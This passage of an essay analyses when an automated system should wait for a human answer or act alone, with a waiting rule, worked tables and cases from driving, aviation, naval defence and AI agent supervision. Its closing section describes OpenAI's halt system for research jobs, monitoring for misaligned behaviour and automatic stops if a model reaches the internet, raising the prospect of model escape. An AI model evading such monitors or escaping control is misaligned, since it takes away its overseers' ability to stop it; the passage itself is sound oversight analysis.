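Suppose instead that the human answers in time with probability F, and that the robot does nothing if no answer comes. In the example with the rational human, waiting is then worth 0.9F instead of 0.9. Acting at once is still worth 0.4, so waiting is better only if F is above 44%. The human's judgement is still perfect and the robot is as uncertain as before, so waiting is worth less only because the answer may not come in time.

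*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a repeated game in which asking has a cost. In one version, the human responds one round later, so asking cannot change how closely the human oversees the machine in the current round. Asking can still be worthwhile because it improves oversight in later rounds. This result assumes that the harm avoided in one later round, after discounting and subtracting the cost of oversight, exceeds the cost of asking.

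A lag of this kind is harmless if the machine faces the same choice many times and each mistake is small, but a driver approaching a fallen load has only one chance.

### A rule for waiting

A machine with a deadline can compare the two options directly. It should wait if

F(B) × h + (1 − F(B)) × s > a

where B is the time available for an answer, F(B) is the chance that an answer arrives within it, h is the value of the human's decision, s is the value of the fallback and a is the value of acting now. All the values are averages on a scale from 0, such as a serious crash, to 1, the best possible outcome.

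B is usually shorter than the whole time budget because the machine needs some of the budget to carry out the answer, or to complete the fallback if no answer comes. If a supervisor is busy with other machines, the time spent in the queue also uses up part of B.

This example of the rule uses the lognormal curve fitted earlier to one group of drivers, which has a median of 3.2 seconds. It assigns invented values of 0.90 to the machine's own decision and 0.98 to the human's.

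| Time for an answer, B | Chance of an answer, F(B) | Human decision, h | Fallback, s | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 95% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.93 | Wait |
| 6.2 s | 92% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.90 | Either |
| 4 s | 67% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.66 | Act |
| 4 s | 67% | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.92 | Wait |
| 4 s | 67% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | Act |

Without a useful fallback, a machine should wait for a human answer when 7 seconds are available but not when only 4 are, and at about 6.2 seconds waiting and acting alone are equally good. The human makes better decisions than the machine in all three cases, but with 4 seconds available, a third of the answers come too late.

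If the fallback is worth 0.80, as a stop in a reasonably safe place might be, waiting becomes worthwhile at 4 seconds, because the break-even time falls from 6.2 to about 3.5 seconds. The fallback is worse than the machine's own decision, but the machine uses it only when nobody answers. At 4 seconds with this fallback, the human's decision must be worth at least 0.95 for waiting to be worthwhile, so the machine should not wait if haste reduces that value to 0.90.

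A fallback also uses up time. Suppose the machine has seven seconds and needs three to stop. It can wait all seven for an answer and have no fallback, or wait four and then stop. The average outcome is almost the same, at 0.93 for the longer wait and 0.92 for the shorter one. But with the longer wait, one person in 20 fails to answer and the outcome is the worst possible. A designer who cares more about avoiding disasters than about the average would choose the shorter wait.

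If the machine can still take its own action at the end of the wait, the fallback is worth as much as acting now (s = a), and waiting is better whenever the human's decision is better than the machine's. With a 7-second wait, the value would be 0.98, compared with 0.90 for acting at once. Auto GCAS does this by leaving the pilot in control until the last moment at which it can still pull up. A machine should therefore act before asking only if its action would become unavailable or less valuable during the wait, or if the delay itself does harm.

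Even a small penalty for delay can make acting at once better than waiting. With 7 seconds available, the average wait is about 3.5 seconds, because most people answer well before the deadline. If each second of delay subtracts 0.01, the value of waiting without a fallback falls from 0.93 to just under 0.90, slightly less than the value of acting at once.

### How urgency changes the chance of an answer

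The response curve in the example comes from drivers who had 20 seconds before they would reach a stationary vehicle. People respond sooner when they have less time, so a machine that used this curve when the driver had only 4 seconds would underestimate the chance of getting an answer.

As a rough guide, Zhang and colleagues' formula predicts takeover times 37% shorter at high urgency than at low urgency. If all response times shrink by that much, the median falls to about 2.0 seconds and the chance of an answer within 4 seconds rises from 67% to 93%. Waiting without a fallback is then worth 0.91, slightly more than acting.

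That advantage disappears if the human's decision is worth 0.97 instead of 0.98. People who answer faster have had less time to look around, and drivers in simulators braked and swerved harder when they had less warning. A designer who measures F under time pressure therefore has to measure h under the same pressure. Combining fast answers from an experiment with time pressure and good decisions from one without it would make waiting look better than it is.

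The curve also describes only a driver's first steering or braking input. A driver asked whether there is room to merge may take 20 seconds or more to judge the speeds of other cars, so few useful answers would arrive within either 4 or 7 seconds.

### When the machine's estimates are wrong

The machine has to estimate the deadline, and errors in the two directions do not cancel out. Suppose it estimates 7 seconds but is equally likely to have 4 or 10. The chance of an answer is 67% at 4 seconds and 99% at 10, which averages 83%. Without a fallback, waiting is then worth only 0.82, compared with 0.93 if the machine had exactly 7 seconds. Most people have already responded by 7 seconds, so three more seconds add fewer answers than three fewer seconds remove.

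The machine may also misjudge its own accuracy. If it rates its decisions at 0.95 when they are worth 0.85, it will act at once even with 7 seconds available, and lose 0.08 on average compared with waiting. It will also miss the human answers that could have shown it was wrong. An underconfident machine asks too often, but each answer gives its designers a chance to notice the error.

A machine's average accuracy in tests may be a poor guide to whether it should wait for a human answer, because it tends to need help in situations the tests did not cover. The fault that makes a decision wrong may also make that decision look reliable. MCAS, for example, pushed the 737 MAX's nose down because a sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high. Estimating the value of intervening first would have relied on the same false reading, so an independent sensor would have been a better check than a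 more careful calculation.

For these reasons, designers should not rely on the machine's own estimates for every number in the rule. They can measure its accuracy in separate tests, use a cautious estimate of the deadline, and, when there is time, have it ask a person in some cases where it would otherwise act. Comparing its choices with the human answers in those cases would show whether its confidence is justified.

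### What authority is worth

The rule counts only the outcome of the current decision. People may have good reasons to keep authority even when a machine would do slightly better on average. Keeping it lets them correct a bad policy before the machine repeats it, explain a decision to those it affects, and stay practised enough to take over when the machine fails. They may also want to decide some things for themselves.

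*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes Electric Elves, an early system of software agents that assisted a group of researchers at the University of Southern California for more than six months. The agents determined when to make a decision themselves and when to pass it to a person, and often transferred control several times because a user had not responded. Users sometimes wanted to influence this reasoning, for instance to make sure that particular decisions came to them.

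A designer could include this in the rule by adding a value v to every decision that a person makes in time. Waiting would then be worth 0.67 × (0.98 + v) at 4 seconds without a fallback, which would exceed 0.90 only if v were at least 0.35, about a third of the difference between the worst outcome and the best. Few people would put that much value on choosing for themselves how to avoid a lorry's load, but they might for a medical decision or the use of a weapon.

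Waiting for a human answer is useful only if the answer comes in time, so designers can often protect human authority better by extending the deadline or improving what the machine does when no answer comes. For example, a vehicle that stops safely instead of choosing a manoeuvre leaves the person nearly every option.

### Approval, veto or stopping afterwards

Besides asking for prior approval or allowing a veto window, a machine can act at once and let a person stop it afterwards.

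The table gives the average value of each arrangement in the off-switch example, where the action is worth 1 with 90% probability and does harm otherwise. The person has a 67% chance of answering within the 4 seconds available, and any answer is correct. Stopping afterwards prevents half the harm if the person responds in time.

| Arrangement | Harmful action costs 5 | Harmful action costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
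| Act without oversight | 0.40 | −1.10 |
| Prior approval | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Veto window | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Stopping afterwards | 0.57 | −0.43 |

When a harmful action costs 5, a veto works better than prior approval because good actions go ahead even if nobody answers. When it costs 20, prior approval works better because harmful actions do not. The difference between the two is

value of veto − value of approval = (1 − F) × average value of an unreviewed action

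A veto is therefore better than approval if the action, without review, does more good than harm on average, and worse if it does more harm. The chance that a person answers affects how much the choice matters, but not which arrangement is better.

The table leaves out the effects of delay. A machine with a veto window has to wait the full 4 seconds unless the person agrees early, while one that needs approval can proceed as soon as the person approves. Acting first and letting the person stop the machine afterwards adds no delay, so it may be the best choice for frequent actions that are easy to undo. It offers little protection if the harm is immediate, such as a collision or the deletion of a file with no backup.

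Inagaki describes a computer simulation that compared such arrangements for the emergency procedure after a steam-generator tube ruptures in a nuclear plant. A veto window gave the shortest expected time to complete the procedure, but letting the computer act and report afterwards put the least mental workload on the operator. This suggests that the fastest arrangement may not be the easiest for the operator, though the simulation did not test real crews.

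Some systems switch between waiting for an operator and acting without one. Inagaki gives the example of the Aegis naval combat system. In one mode, weapon delivery is automatic but an operator must press the fire button. In another, the ship's defences work without the operator, for threats that leave too little time to complete the required actions.

The calculation also assumes that everyone who answers has thought about the question. Suppose a person always answers in time, but considers only 70% of requests properly and approves the rest unread. If a harmful action counts as a loss of 20, the value of prior approval falls from 0.90 to 0.30, yet the machine's records would show a prompt answer to every request. A veto window has a similar weakness, because silence doesn't show whether the person has checked the proposal or never saw it.

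### People supervising AI agents

People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing software, face the same choices. Most of this work doesn't require a response within seconds, but one person may have to answer several agents.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, cite usage data from OpenAI's coding agent Codex showing that people ran several agents at once and stepped in to clarify, review or correct the agents' work. They also cite an internal study at the AI company Anthropic, in which employees had to manage competing requests from agents and developed tools to sort them. OpenTable, a restaurant booking company, can adjust when its AI customer-service agents refer a case to staff, depending on how many staff are available.

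In one example in the paper, an agent building a daily sales report asks which time zone defines a business day. Another agent, writing a checkout page, asks whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have paused to wait for the same person. Pausing wastes some time, but the agents can still do either job correctly tomorrow. Under the waiting rule, they have little reason to guess, because this fallback is nearly as good as an immediate answer.

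An agent may be able to find the answer itself, for example in old records. Wang and colleagues calculate how the chance of success falls with each failed search. In an invented example, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. After three failures, the next search has only an 8% chance, and asking a person becomes more attractive.

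They also found that an agent with other work to do may benefit from asking its question before doing that work. Suppose the person is available in a quarter of all periods, and the agent has four periods of work that do not depend on the answer. If the agent asks at the start, there is a 68% chance that the answer arrives before the work runs out, and the average delay beyond that point is about 1.3 periods. If it finishes the work before asking, the average delay is four periods. However, asking early may interrupt the person unnecessarily or hold up another agent's question.

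Wang and colleagues proved that no method that scores each agent's question separately can always give the best order. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its costs were within 0.07% of the minimum on average, and 18% to 31% lower than those of three common rules for deciding when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a trial with AI agents doing purchasing tasks.

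The model penalizes the agents' delays and searches, interruptions, and use of the person's time. But it assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that their availability does not depend on how many questions arrive. It therefore shows how agents could share a reliable supervisor, but does not address how reliable a supervisor remains after answering questions all day.

Speed matters more when an agent is doing something dangerous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system tracks the company's research jobs and works with its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, which counts the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene".

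The figure therefore excludes the time staff need to notice a problem and decide what to do. If someone takes two minutes to see an alert and three to judge whether it is serious (both invented figures), the model could continue for more than five and a half minutes. An agent that issues one command a second could issue 300 commands before the decision and another 35 after it. Halving the time to notice and decide would save two and a half minutes, compared with about 17 seconds from halving the time it takes to stop a job.

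Some of OpenAI's stops do not wait for a person. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company trains its models without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Control Room is also designed to stop model output if Control Room itself fails. In both cases a false alarm interrupts a research job that staff can restart, while a missed escape could cause lasting harm, so stopping first and asking afterwards is the better choice under Sheridan and Parasuraman's comparison.
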